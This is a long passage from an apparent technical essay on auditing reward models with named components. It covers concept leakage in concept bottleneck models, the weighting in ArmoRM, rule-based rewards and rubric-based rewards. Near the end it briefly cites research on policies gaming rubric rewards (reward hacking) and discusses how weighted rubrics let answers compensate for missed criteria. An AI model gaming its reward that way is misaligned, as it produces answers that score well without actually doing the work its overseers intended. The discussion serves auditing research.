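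HelpSteer2 is only partly independent of ArmoRM's training data, although the post calls it independent. The appendix by Wang and colleagues does not list it, and most of its prompts come from a different kind of source than HelpSteer's. But NVIDIA produced both datasets, based HelpSteer2's rating instructions largely on HelpSteer's, and generated 19 percent of HelpSteer2's answers with models related to those used for HelpSteer. Success on HelpSteer2 would show that a head can reproduce NVIDIA's idea of helpfulness on new prompts, which is useful to know but is not an independent measure of helpfulness.

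Even there, the evidence for separate components is weak. On 200 pairs of answers that differed mainly in helpfulness, the supposed safety head scored 71 percent and the helpfulness head scored 67 percent. The difference is eight pairs, and the answers in a pair could still differ by a point on correctness and the other attributes.

The post also reports a correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness heads. This matches the correlation in the HelpSteer2 ratings, but the two are different types of correlation, computed on different answers, so the match doesn't confirm either number. The published ratings are the better evidence. They show that people seldom separate the two qualities, and heads trained on such ratings should show the same pattern.

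According to the post, the heads' weights point in nearly independent directions, so the correlations between their scores must come from the internal state. Independent weights can still produce correlated scores. If one head uses only the first number of the internal state and another uses only the second, their weights are independent, but their scores will rise and fall together whenever the two numbers do. The post attributes the correlations to Llama-3's original training. However, ArmoRM's extractor had also learned from preference pairs, which could have had the same effect. Fitting the same heads to the original Llama-3 and comparing the correlations would help separate the two causes.

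## Can a named score carry information its name does not mention?

One answer may score 0.83 for safety and another 0.81 because of a difference unrelated to safety. The reward model's combining layer uses the exact scores, so that difference also affects the final reward. Researchers call this leakage. They have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, the family that includes Laguna and colleagues' reward model, and mostly with images.

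### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. One network, the concept predictor, turns the input into scores for named concepts. A second network, the label predictor, receives only those scores and predicts the target. In the standard example, the input is a photograph of a bird, the concepts are features such as red plumage or a pointed beak, and the target is the species. People can read the scores as reasons for the prediction and can correct them. If the model misses the red plumage, an expert can set that score to 1, and the label predictor predicts the species again.

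A reward model with named components has much the same layout. The feature extractor and heads act as the concept predictor, the combining layer acts as the label predictor, and the target is the annotators' preference. ArmoRM differs slightly because its gating network also takes the prompt as input.

Developers can pass the concept scores on as decimals (soft concepts) or round them to yes or no (hard concepts). They can also train the two networks in three ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, developers train the concept predictor first, then train the label predictor on its outputs. In joint training, both learn at once, so errors in the final prediction can change the concept scores. ArmoRM used sequential training, and Laguna and colleagues used joint training.

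### Odd and even digits

The best-known demonstration of leakage is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a concept predictor to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A label predictor then used those two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. Half of the digits were odd, so the label predictor would have been right 50 percent of the time if the scores had carried only those correct answers, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

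The training was sequential, so the concept predictor was never rewarded for telling odd from even, but it was more confident about some digits than others. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the 9 might score 0.02 and the 0 might score 0.0001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the label predictor can tell them apart. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so it preserves some of the layout of the data. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images varied, and that position was enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time.

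Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a version of this test with a simpler label predictor and got 67 percent accuracy. That fell to about 50 percent when they rounded the concept scores to yes or no.

Soft scores can predict the target even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues also drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and treated the side an image fell on as a concept. Soft scores for one such concept predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59 percent accuracy, and scores for 100 reached 92 percent. High accuracy on the target is therefore no evidence that the named concepts are the right ones, or that the model uses them as their names suggest. The same caution applies to a reward model's benchmark score.

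### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the target that the soft scores add once the true concepts are known:

$$\text{leakage} = I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here y is the target, c is the true concepts and ĉ is the predicted scores. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is sure to happen has an entropy of 0.

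Suppose fact-checkers judge 100 answers to be honest, and annotators like 50 of them. Knowing that an answer is honest leaves a coin toss about whether annotators liked it, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. Now suppose an honesty head gives these scores:

| Honesty score | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 40 |

Anyone who sees the score can now guess correctly 80 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

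$$H(y \mid \hat{c}, c) = -0.8 \log_2 0.8 - 0.2 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$$

and the leakage is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Every answer was honest and every score was high, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found no fault with this head. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the same point about concept models in general: even accurate concepts can leak.

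With real data, researchers have to estimate both entropies. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to predict the target from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the soft scores together. The difference between the classifiers' average losses is the leakage estimate. They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. The estimates generally fell when they reduced that information, but the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests, another tree-based method, often gave negative estimates, even though the true amount of information cannot be negative. An auditor who reports a leakage figure should therefore say which classifier produced it.

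Makonnen and colleagues also trained joint models on artificial data and varied the weight given to the concept labels relative to the target. Leakage fell as that weight increased. Laguna and colleagues weighted the concept labels and the target equally in their reward model.

An average over a whole dataset can hide where leakage occurs. Ragkousis and Parbhoo built a decision tree from yes/no concepts to predict the label, then let soft scores split its final groups further. In a small test with handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, soft scores added splits in only three of 15 groups. In one of these, accuracy rose from 45 to 58 percent, with 0.23 bits of leakage at the new split. For a reward model, a similar breakdown might show that a head leaks on medical questions but not on requests for code.

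### Leakage between concepts

The honesty head in the worked example leaks information about the target. A score can also leak information about another concept, as when a safety score reveals how long an answer is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally distinguishes the two. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score reveals more about the target than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage occurs when the score reveals more about a second concept than the first concept's true value does.

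The comparison with true values matters because the concepts themselves can be related. HelpSteer2's human ratings of helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so two heads that reproduce this correlation are not necessarily leaking, and only what they share beyond it would count as leakage.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed how the two kinds can occur together. They generated three independent numbers, x, y and z, and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. Its only concepts were "x is positive" and "y is positive". If just one of those is true, the answer depends on z, so the true concepts give the right answer only 75 percent of the time. The jointly trained model was right more than 90 percent of the time because its scores for x and y also carried information about z. Each score could predict whether z was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5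 is guessing. Adding a third, unnamed score didn't reliably help, because that score did not consistently learn z. Even when all three concepts had names and labels, each score still carried some information about the other two.

If annotators like funny answers but the reward model has no humor component, joint training can make the helpfulness score partly reflect humor. People reading the component scores would then think a funny answer was unusually helpful, and wouldn't see that the model lacks a score for humor.

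*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies published measures of both kinds to four designs. The standard design gives each concept one score, while CEM and ProbCBM give each concept a list of numbers.

| Design | Task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These figures come from one training run of each design, so small differences mean little. The pattern fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that the richer representations in CEMs tend to increase leakage. ECBM's near-zero leakage scores are misleading, however, because it predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts. Its concepts leak little, but they don't explain its predictions. An auditor has to check that the final score depends on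 the named components before treating low leakage as a good sign.

### Whether yes/no concepts end leakage

Rounding removes the decimals, and Lockhart and colleagues conclude that it prevents leakage completely. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also treat a model with hard concepts as leakage-free, because they define leakage as what soft scores add to hard ones. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that 100 random concepts still predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78 percent accuracy after rounding. They warn that leakage may always be a problem for concepts learned by a black box. Makonnen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that leakage persists in a weaker form with hard concepts.

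Part of the disagreement is about what "leakage" means. A hundred correct answers can describe an image quite well, even if the questions are meaningless. Under the formula above, this is not leakage, because the true concepts already contain the information. It is still a problem for anyone who assumes that a concept is relevant because it helps the prediction.

But even by the formula, hard predictions can leak information if their mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose that, for the same 100 honest answers, a yes/no honesty head wrongly marks 20 of the disliked answers as dishonest and gets the other 80 right. A "no" then reveals that annotators disliked the answer. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.76 bits, so the leakage is 0.24 bits, almost as much as with the decimals. Independent training offers some protection, because a label predictor trained only on true concept labels can't learn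 the pattern in the mistakes.

Recent experiments suggest that rounding concept scores works well at keeping out information their names do not mention. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained models on shuffled concept labels. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. A standard model with hard (rounded) concepts stayed at or near chance, while LF-CBM, which uses continuous scores, was almost as accurate as with the true labels. When the researchers gave LF-CBM the correct value of every concept, its accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests that it had depended on other information in the scores.

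Rounding also discards real uncertainty. If a photograph is too blurred to show the beak, a score of 0.5 is more useful than a forced yes or no. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep this information by running the concept predictor many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. On artificial data where uncertainty was informative, this raised accuracy from 52 percent with ordinary rounding to 95 percent. On the digits, accuracy stayed at 50 percent, so the method did not bring the leak back. Averaging the unrounded scores did bring it back, with accuracy at 65 percent.

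### The cost in accuracy

The accuracy a model loses without leakage depends mainly on how much its concepts leave out. Ragkousis and Parbhoo compared hard and soft concepts on three incomplete sets. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, and all models used the same type of label predictor.

| Task | Hard concepts | Soft, sequential | Soft, joint | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
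| Digits, from features such as width and slant | 46.3 | 52.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Bird species, from 45 of 112 concepts | 56.1 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 84.4 |
| Survival in intensive care, from organ-failure scores | 82.7 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 92.7 |

On the digits, joint training raised accuracy by 52 points over hard concepts but made the concept scores less accurate (83 percent instead of 90). The scores meant to describe width and slant partly encoded the digit's identity instead. On the intensive care data, joint training gained only one point over hard concepts.

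Espinosa Zarlenga argues from results like these that some leakage is benign. In most real tasks nobody can list every relevant concept, so a model that uses only the listed ones will be inaccurate. In the paper's main example, a leak-resistant model with 22 bird concepts identified 47.6 percent of species correctly, while a hybrid model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3 percent. The hybrid's named concepts were about as accurate as the other model's, and it responded well when people corrected them, because training had penalized wrong predictions made after the true concepts were filled in. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models.

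This is a good case for using the hybrid model to identify birds, but a weaker defense of its explanations, because 500 small weights can have a large combined effect even if none of them reaches the top five. The gain of almost 26 points suggests that they did have such an effect. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that people can't fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but replies that an incomplete set of concepts never explains everything, with or without leakage. The paper also does not resolve the concern that leakage can make a model fail on unfamiliar data.

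For an audit, the location of the extra information matters as much as the amount. A developer who adds a component named "other" admits that the other names don't cover everything, and an auditor can measure how much "other" contributes. If the same information is spread through the honesty and safety scores, the list of components looks complete when it isn't.

### How a general preference can enter every head

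ArmoRM has several conditions that encourage leakage. Its heads produce soft scores, its gating network learned from those scores rather than from true ratings, and 19 names can't cover everything people like in an answer. The heads also take as input an internal state that had already been trained to predict overall preference.

Training can lead the heads to use that general signal, because linear regression uses any number in the internal state that helps predict the ratings. If the answers that GPT-4 rated as honest were also mostly answers that people like, general appeal helps predict the honesty ratings, and the honesty head will include some of it. The head then works well when honest answers are also the appealing ones, but not when an answer is a charming lie.

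Suppose each head's score is the quality it names, q, plus the same share a of a general preference signal s. ArmoRM's weights add up to one, so before the length correction the final score is

$$R = \sum_k g_k (q_k + a s) = \sum_k g_k q_k + a s$$

The general signal reaches the total score in full, whatever the weights are. For example, two answers may be equally helpful, honest and safe, while the general signal adds 0.1 to each of the first answer's scores. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first answer wins by 0.1. In the breakdown, 0.05 of that appears under helpfulness, 0.03 under honesty and 0.02 under safety, although the answers don't differ in any of these. Moving all the weight to honesty would still leave a gap of 0.1.

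If the verbosity head also contained the signal, the length correction would remove part of it. In the earlier example about cooked rice, the correction subtracts 0.37 times the verbosity score, so 63 percent of the shared signal would remain. Multi-Head ProbeRM's extractor also learned from preference pairs first, but the model takes a plain average of five heads without such a correction, so the whole signal would remain.

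This calculation shows what could happen, but the size of a in either model has to be measured. An auditor could estimate it by comparing how well trusted ratings predict new preferences with and without the heads' scores. Any improvement from adding the scores could be due to leakage but wouldn't prove it, because a rating of 3 out of 4 covers a range of answers. A head that distinguishes a low 3 from a high 3 adds information about preferences while measuring only the quality it is named for. The bird concepts mostly avoid this problem because a beak is usually either pointed or not.

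Rounding is also a less practical remedy in a reward model. Five equally weighted yes/no heads can produce only six different final scores, so many pairs of answers would tie, and training would often have no basis for preferring one answer to the other.

Laguna and colleagues found that extra concept labels barely helped when Llama-3 8B was the feature extractor, and that its internal states already correlated strongly with the ten concepts. They interpret this as possible leakage from UltraFeedback into the extractor and warn against relying blindly on its outputs. However, Llama-3 is also a stronger model than Llama-2, so it might represent qualities such as correctness more clearly without having seen these particular answers. Comparing two copies of one model, only one of which was trained on UltraFeedback, would distinguish between these explanations. The same doubt applies to ArmoRM,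 which is also based on Llama-3 8B.

Their own experiment cannot reveal task leakage as the formula defines it, because they calculated the preference labels from the concept ratings. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and the soft scores cannot add any information about the labels. Leakage between the concepts is still possible.

### Intended and unintended features

A leakage estimate measures how much information leaks but doesn't identify it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) instead listed features that might influence a reward, then measured the effect of each. It studied two versions of an open reward model with a single score, before and after training on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text as having or lacking each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets, and the other 17 features, such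 as eloquence and positive sentiment, were unintended.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression that predicts the reward from the features:

$$r = \alpha_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_{j} \beta_j \, x_j + \text{error}$$

Each x is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α absorbs differences between prompts. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other measured features stay the same. The β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training to 2.09 afterwards, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore moved the reward towards its intended target, but eloquence still added points.

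In a second test, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with human rankings fell from 74 to 71 percent. Sentiment was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds of a new ranking error rose by about 13 percent.

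The reward model ranked 26 percent of the original pairs against the human choice, but not all of these are clear errors. Where its ranking differed from the human choice both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo picked the same answer as the people only 34 percent of the time. Many of the paired answers were nearly indistinguishable. GPT-4 Turbo may share some of the reward model's biases, so its agreement with the reward model doesn't show the people were wrong.

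Revel and colleagues did not test named components, but an auditor could run the same regression on the output of a single head. If eloquence still raised the honesty score among answers that fact-checkers found equally honest, the auditor would know that the score also reflects eloquence, which its name does not mention. The method finds only the features on its list, so it works best alongside a leakage estimate, which can suggest that the list is incomplete.

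## What can be verified about how the components are weighted?

An auditor needs to know how much each component counts, even if every component measures exactly what its name says. ArmoRM's design makes this easy to establish for a single prompt, but claims about the weights across all prompts are much harder to check.

### The exact breakdown for one prompt

ArmoRM gives two answers to the same prompt the same weights, so the gap between their final scores splits into one term per component, with nothing left over:

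$$R_A - R_B = \sum_k g_k \,(r'_{A,k} - r'_{B,k})$$

Here g is a weight and r′ is a component score after the length correction. In the invented example about cooked rice, the one-sentence Answer A beat the longer Answer B by 0.075. That gap breaks down as follows:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| A minus B, corrected scores | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | |
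| Contribution to the gap | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.075 |

Corrected helpfulness accounts for 80 percent of A's lead, and corrected safety accounts for the other 20 percent. Anyone with the weights and the component scores can repeat this calculation. They can do the same for Laguna and colleagues' concept bottleneck reward model, because its weights also depend only on the prompt.

The breakdown would fail if the weights also depended on the answer. Two answers could both score 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, yet one would get a total of 0.68 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other 0.52 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The component scores would not explain the gap because they are identical. ArmoRM has the same problem when someone compares answers to different prompts, so its breakdown is exact only for answers to the same prompt.

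### The hidden weight on verbosity

In the rice example, collecting the verbosity terms turned a weight of 0.1 into a coefficient of −0.27. The same step works for any number of components:

$$R = \sum_{k \ne v} g_k r_k + \Big(g_v - \sum_k g_k \lambda_k\Big) r_v$$

The subscript v stands for verbosity, and λ sets the size of the length correction. Verbosity's own λ is 1, so its weight cancels and the coefficient becomes

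$$-\sum_{k \ne v} g_k \lambda_k$$

The gating network's output for verbosity therefore has no direct effect on the score. Raising it only leaves less weight for the other components, because the weights must add up to one. If the network raised the verbosity weight from 0.1 to 0.55 in the rice example and halved the other two weights, every coefficient, including the one on verbosity, would be half as large, and the ranking of the answers would stay the same. A reader looking at the weights would wrongly think that length now mattered much more.

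Listing the length correction separately also changes the breakdown of A's lead, as it did for a single score. On raw scores, A is 0.10 behind on helpfulness, which reduces its lead by 0.060. The answers tie on safety. A's verbosity score is 0.50 lower, which adds 0.135, so the lead is again 0.075. A appears to have won by being more helpful when the scores are corrected, but on raw scores it appears to have been slightly less helpful and to have won by being short.

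The negative coefficient on verbosity offsets the credit for length that the other heads give, so it doesn't mean that ArmoRM scores long answers lower overall. But if the other λ's are all positive, the gating network can't give verbosity a positive coefficient, even for a prompt that asks for a 2,000-word essay. It can only reduce the penalty by shifting weight to components with a small λ. Wang and colleagues don't list the λ's in their paper, so an auditor needs the released model to calculate the coefficient.

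### Weights need units

Weights set an exact exchange rate between components. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.2 in safety. But each weight depends on the units of its component. If a developer reports helpfulness on HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, a score of 0.70 becomes 2.8 and the weight of 0.6 becomes 0.15. Their product is 0.42 either way, so final scores don't change, but safety now appears to count twice as much as helpfulness.

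ArmoRM puts ratings on a common range of 0 to 1, but one point is then worth 0.25 on HelpSteer's five-level scale and 0.11 on UltraFeedback's scale of 1 to 10. If ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads had equal weights, a one-point higher rating from HelpSteer's human raters would count more than twice as much as a one-point higher rating from GPT-4, which rated the UltraFeedback responses.

A common range also doesn't give the components equal influence. People who build composite indicators, such as university league tables, have long had this problem. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who grades staff on publications, teaching and office work with a weight of one third each. If the three scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the final grade and the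 other two for 11 percent each. (The paper prints 1.6 percent for each of those, but the three shares have to add up to 100.)

Giving all three scores the same variance doesn't solve the problem if some of them are correlated. If the scores for teaching and office work have a correlation of 0.7, the final grade shares 66 percent of its variation with each of them and only 23 percent with publications. A researcher could fairly complain that the three scores aren't equally important, as the formula implies they are.

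Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices, including the Human Development Index, and found that an indicator's declared importance often differed greatly from its measured effect. In most cases, because the indicators were correlated, no set of non-negative weights adding up to one could produce the declared importance. The weights from ArmoRM's gating network have the same two restrictions.

A variable's importance can be measured as the share of an index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that variable stayed fixed. An auditor could calculate this for each component of a reward model by collecting many answers to each prompt. The calculation should compare answers to the same prompt, because the model learned to make those comparisons.

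### Components that nearly duplicate each other

Suppose the helpfulness and honesty heads give the same score to every answer. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the final score, so these two models are equivalent:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in Model P | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weights in Model Q | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The first appears to weight helpfulness six times as heavily as honesty, and the second does the reverse. No preference data could distinguish them, and training might produce either, depending on details such as the random starting values. Chang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in additive models with overlapping features.

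Real components are rarely identical, but helpfulness and correctness ratings come close in HelpSteer2. When two components are this similar, Models P and Q differ on the few answers where the heads disagree. Suppose a charming lie scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for honesty, while a candid but limited answer scores 0.5 for both. If their safety scores are equal, Model P ranks the lie higher (0.51 to 0.35 before adding safety), while Model Q ranks the candid answer higher (0.35 to 0.26). An honesty audit is mostly about such cases, which may be too rare in the training data to determine the weights.

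If weights can't be negative, each of the two weights must lie between 0 and their sum of 0.7. The model by Laguna and colleagues has no such limit, so weights of 1.7 for helpfulness and −1.0 for honesty would fit just as well, and a reader who saw them would conclude that the model penalizes honesty.

A gating network makes the weights harder to interpret, because it can change how weight is split between near-duplicate components from one prompt to the next without affecting the scores. If the honesty weight jumps from 0.1 to 0.6, an auditor should check whether the helpfulness weight fell by the same amount. Reporting the combined weight of near-duplicates is safer. To separate them, the auditor needs pairs of answers that the components rank differently, such as an appealing lie and an honest refusal to guess.

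### A different weighting for every prompt

The credit model's ten subscale weights fit on one line, but ArmoRM computes a new set of 19 weights for each prompt. It does this with a gating network of roughly six million parameters, which takes its input from an eight-billion-parameter model. An auditor can compute the weights for as many prompts as time allows, but can't determine the weights for other prompts by inspection.

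*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) points out that if a deep network can freely set the coefficients of a linear formula for each input, the whole model is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network. ArmoRM is more restricted because its weights don't depend on the answer, but they can change with the prompt, so the warning still applies across prompts.

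Sampling still provides some evidence. Suppose a developer states that safety always has a weight of at least 0.2 on requests about weapons. If an auditor draws 3,000 such requests at random and finds no exception, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of exceptions is below 0.1 percent. That still allows for up to 1,000 exceptions in a million requests. The estimate also covers only requests like those in the sample, so it is weak evidence about requests in an unusual language or requests that someone has worded to lower the safety weight.

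The 2018 paper's remedy is to require coefficients that change only slowly with the input, so that the formula is meaningful across similar inputs. The ArmoRM paper describes no such requirement, so nothing in the training prevents a small change of wording from shifting the weights. An auditor could test for this by paraphrasing each prompt several times and comparing the weights.

### Constraints that hold for every prompt

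Some claims about weighting can be verified without sampling, because the model's structure guarantees them. For example, ArmoRM's weights can't be negative, so an answer that scores at least as well as another on every corrected component never gets a lower final score. Anyone can confirm this for all prompts by reading the code. The guarantee doesn't hold for the raw scores, because of the negative coefficient on verbosity, or for the concept bottleneck model, which allows negative weights.

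A developer could add a minimum weight in the same way. If s is the share that the gating network gives to safety, the formula

$$g_{\text{safety}} = 0.2 + 0.8\, s$$

keeps the weight at 0.2 or more whatever the prompt is, provided the other weights share what remains. A maximum weight would limit how much a component could add, but only if its score also had limits, as the credit model's subscales do. ArmoRM's heads are linear, so their scores can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the ratings had.

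Fixed weights are the strictest constraint and the easiest to audit. Multi-Head ProbeRM, which uses five equal weights, shows that a reward model with fixed weights can still perform reasonably well. But fixed weights rule out adjusting the weighting for each prompt, which ArmoRM was designed to do. A developer could write two sets of weights, one for dangerous requests and one for everything else, but would then need a way to identify dangerous requests. If another network does this, the auditor has to test its classifications as well.

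### Rules with fitted weights

Some designs have people write down what the reward should favor. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI broke the desired behavior into 21 propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "Response contains a short apology" and "Uses language that is threatening". They also wrote rules to rank combinations of propositions. When the policy should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer that complies.

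A language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i$$

Each φ is either one of the grader's probabilities or a probability, calculated from them, that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal". R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness preferences.

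People write the propositions and the ranking, but Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that the total reward would put artificial example answers in the right order. The fitting uses at most 23 features for each type of request and takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, so an auditor with the same data and reward model could repeat it. The auditor could also test the ranking without examining individual weights, by counting how often a worse answer scores higher than the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3 percent of comparisons for requests that called for a firm refusal and 1.5 percent for requests that the policy should answer. These rates may be too low, because the team had used the same rules to filter the example answers.

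The paper's appendix also tests hand-set weights. An ideal answer got 1 point, one with minor style faults got 1/3, a bad refusal or an illogical answer got −1/3, and disallowed content got −1. A second version multiplied these scores by 10. The table gives percentages for policies trained on each reward. The headings of its first two columns follow the paper's text, since the appendix appears to have swapped them.

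| Weights | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
| Set by hand | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| Set by hand, times 10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Fitted, without R_rm on safety prompts | 94.1 | 91.3 | 74.4 |

The two sets of hand-written weights have identical ratios but had very different effects on style. They differed only in their size relative to R_rm, which again depends on the units. A developer who published only the ratios would omit this relative size, which is the most important fact about the weighting.

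The last row is encouraging for auditors because removing the opaque reward model on safety prompts increased needless refusals by only 2.4 points. Each of the two figures compared has a standard error of more than one point. But prompts unrelated to safety still used R_rm, and Mu and colleagues expect explicit rules to be harder to define for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

### Rubrics with written weights

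A rubric goes further by giving each prompt its own list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used lists of 7 to 20 items for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each item had one of four labels, and the researchers chose a weight for each label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A language model acts as the judge and marks each item as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share of items met:

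$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has one item of each kind. The essential item is to tell the user to call an ambulance, and the pitfall is to suggest waiting until tomorrow. The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that mentions the ambulance and avoids the pitfall, but meets neither of the other items, scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. An answer that never mentions the ambulance but meets everything else gets the same score. Anyone who reads the rubric can see that the two answers tie, and can object to that.

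In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which applies rubrics to questions about images, instead uses a veto. An answer that falls into a listed pitfall loses its credit for the other criteria and for a correct final answer. Such rules are as easy to read as weights, and they state priorities that a weighted sum can't guarantee.

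The written weights don't fully specify the reward, so an auditor also needs the formula that combines them. Researchers treat penalties differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts them and then raises any negative total to zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how policies game rubrics, instead gives credit for each fault avoided. For a rubric with one requirement worth 1 and one fault worth −2, the first formula gives 0 to both an empty answer and an answer that meets the requirement but commits the fault. The second gives the empty answer 0.67 and the faulty one 0.33.

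In the main experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, OpenAI language models wrote the rubric items and decided which were essential, using reference answers as a guide. People chose only the four numerical weights. With 7 to 20 items for each of 40,000 questions, there are at least 280,000 criteria, so an auditor has to sample here too. But each sampled rubric is a page of plain English that a doctor could correct, unlike 19 weights from a gating network.

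The versions that were easiest to audit did not perform best. One applied the same short list of equally weighted, generic criteria to every prompt. It did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what particular questions required. Reward models that apply the same few named components to everything may have the same problem. The best results overall came from "implicit aggregation", in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single grade from 1 to 10. The weights then only guide the judge, and nobody can check the sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe explicit weights as more interpretable but hard to tune and sometimes brittle.

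### Equal weights and confident judges

Many systems use the judge's confidence in place of a plain yes or no. This avoids ties, but it lets the judge's habits affect the weighting. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the gain of a criterion as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight times this gain.

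Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, and the judge's gain is 0.9 for the first but only 0.2 for the other two, perhaps because their wording is vague. Answer A meets only the first criterion, and answer B meets only the other two. B should score twice as high as A, but on average B gets (0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.13 and A gets 0.9/3 = 0.30.

Fan and colleagues split the gap between any two answers exactly into three parts:

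$$R_i - R_j = \text{base} + \text{imbalance} + \text{residual}$$

The base is what the gap would be if all the gains were equal, and the imbalance is the effect of unequal gains. The residual is the judge's remaining error on these answers. In the example, the base is +0.14 and the imbalance is −0.31. With Mistral-7B as the judge on a dataset with known correct verdicts, the scores ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86 percent when it favored the worse answer.

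Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain would make each one count in proportion to its written weight, but it can also make the reward less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct verdicts, the share of answer groups ranked without any error fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. They got better results by capping how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

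### Declared weights and gates in CONCUR

Training can change the weights once more, after the reward is complete. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained policies on maths, code, instruction following and writing, with several rewards for each task. One is the primary reward, such as for a correct maths answer, and the others are auxiliary, such as for a short answer. All have a declared weight of 1. A written rule, or gate, gives the primary reward priority by preventing the auxiliary reward from being higher than the primary when an answer fails on the primary.

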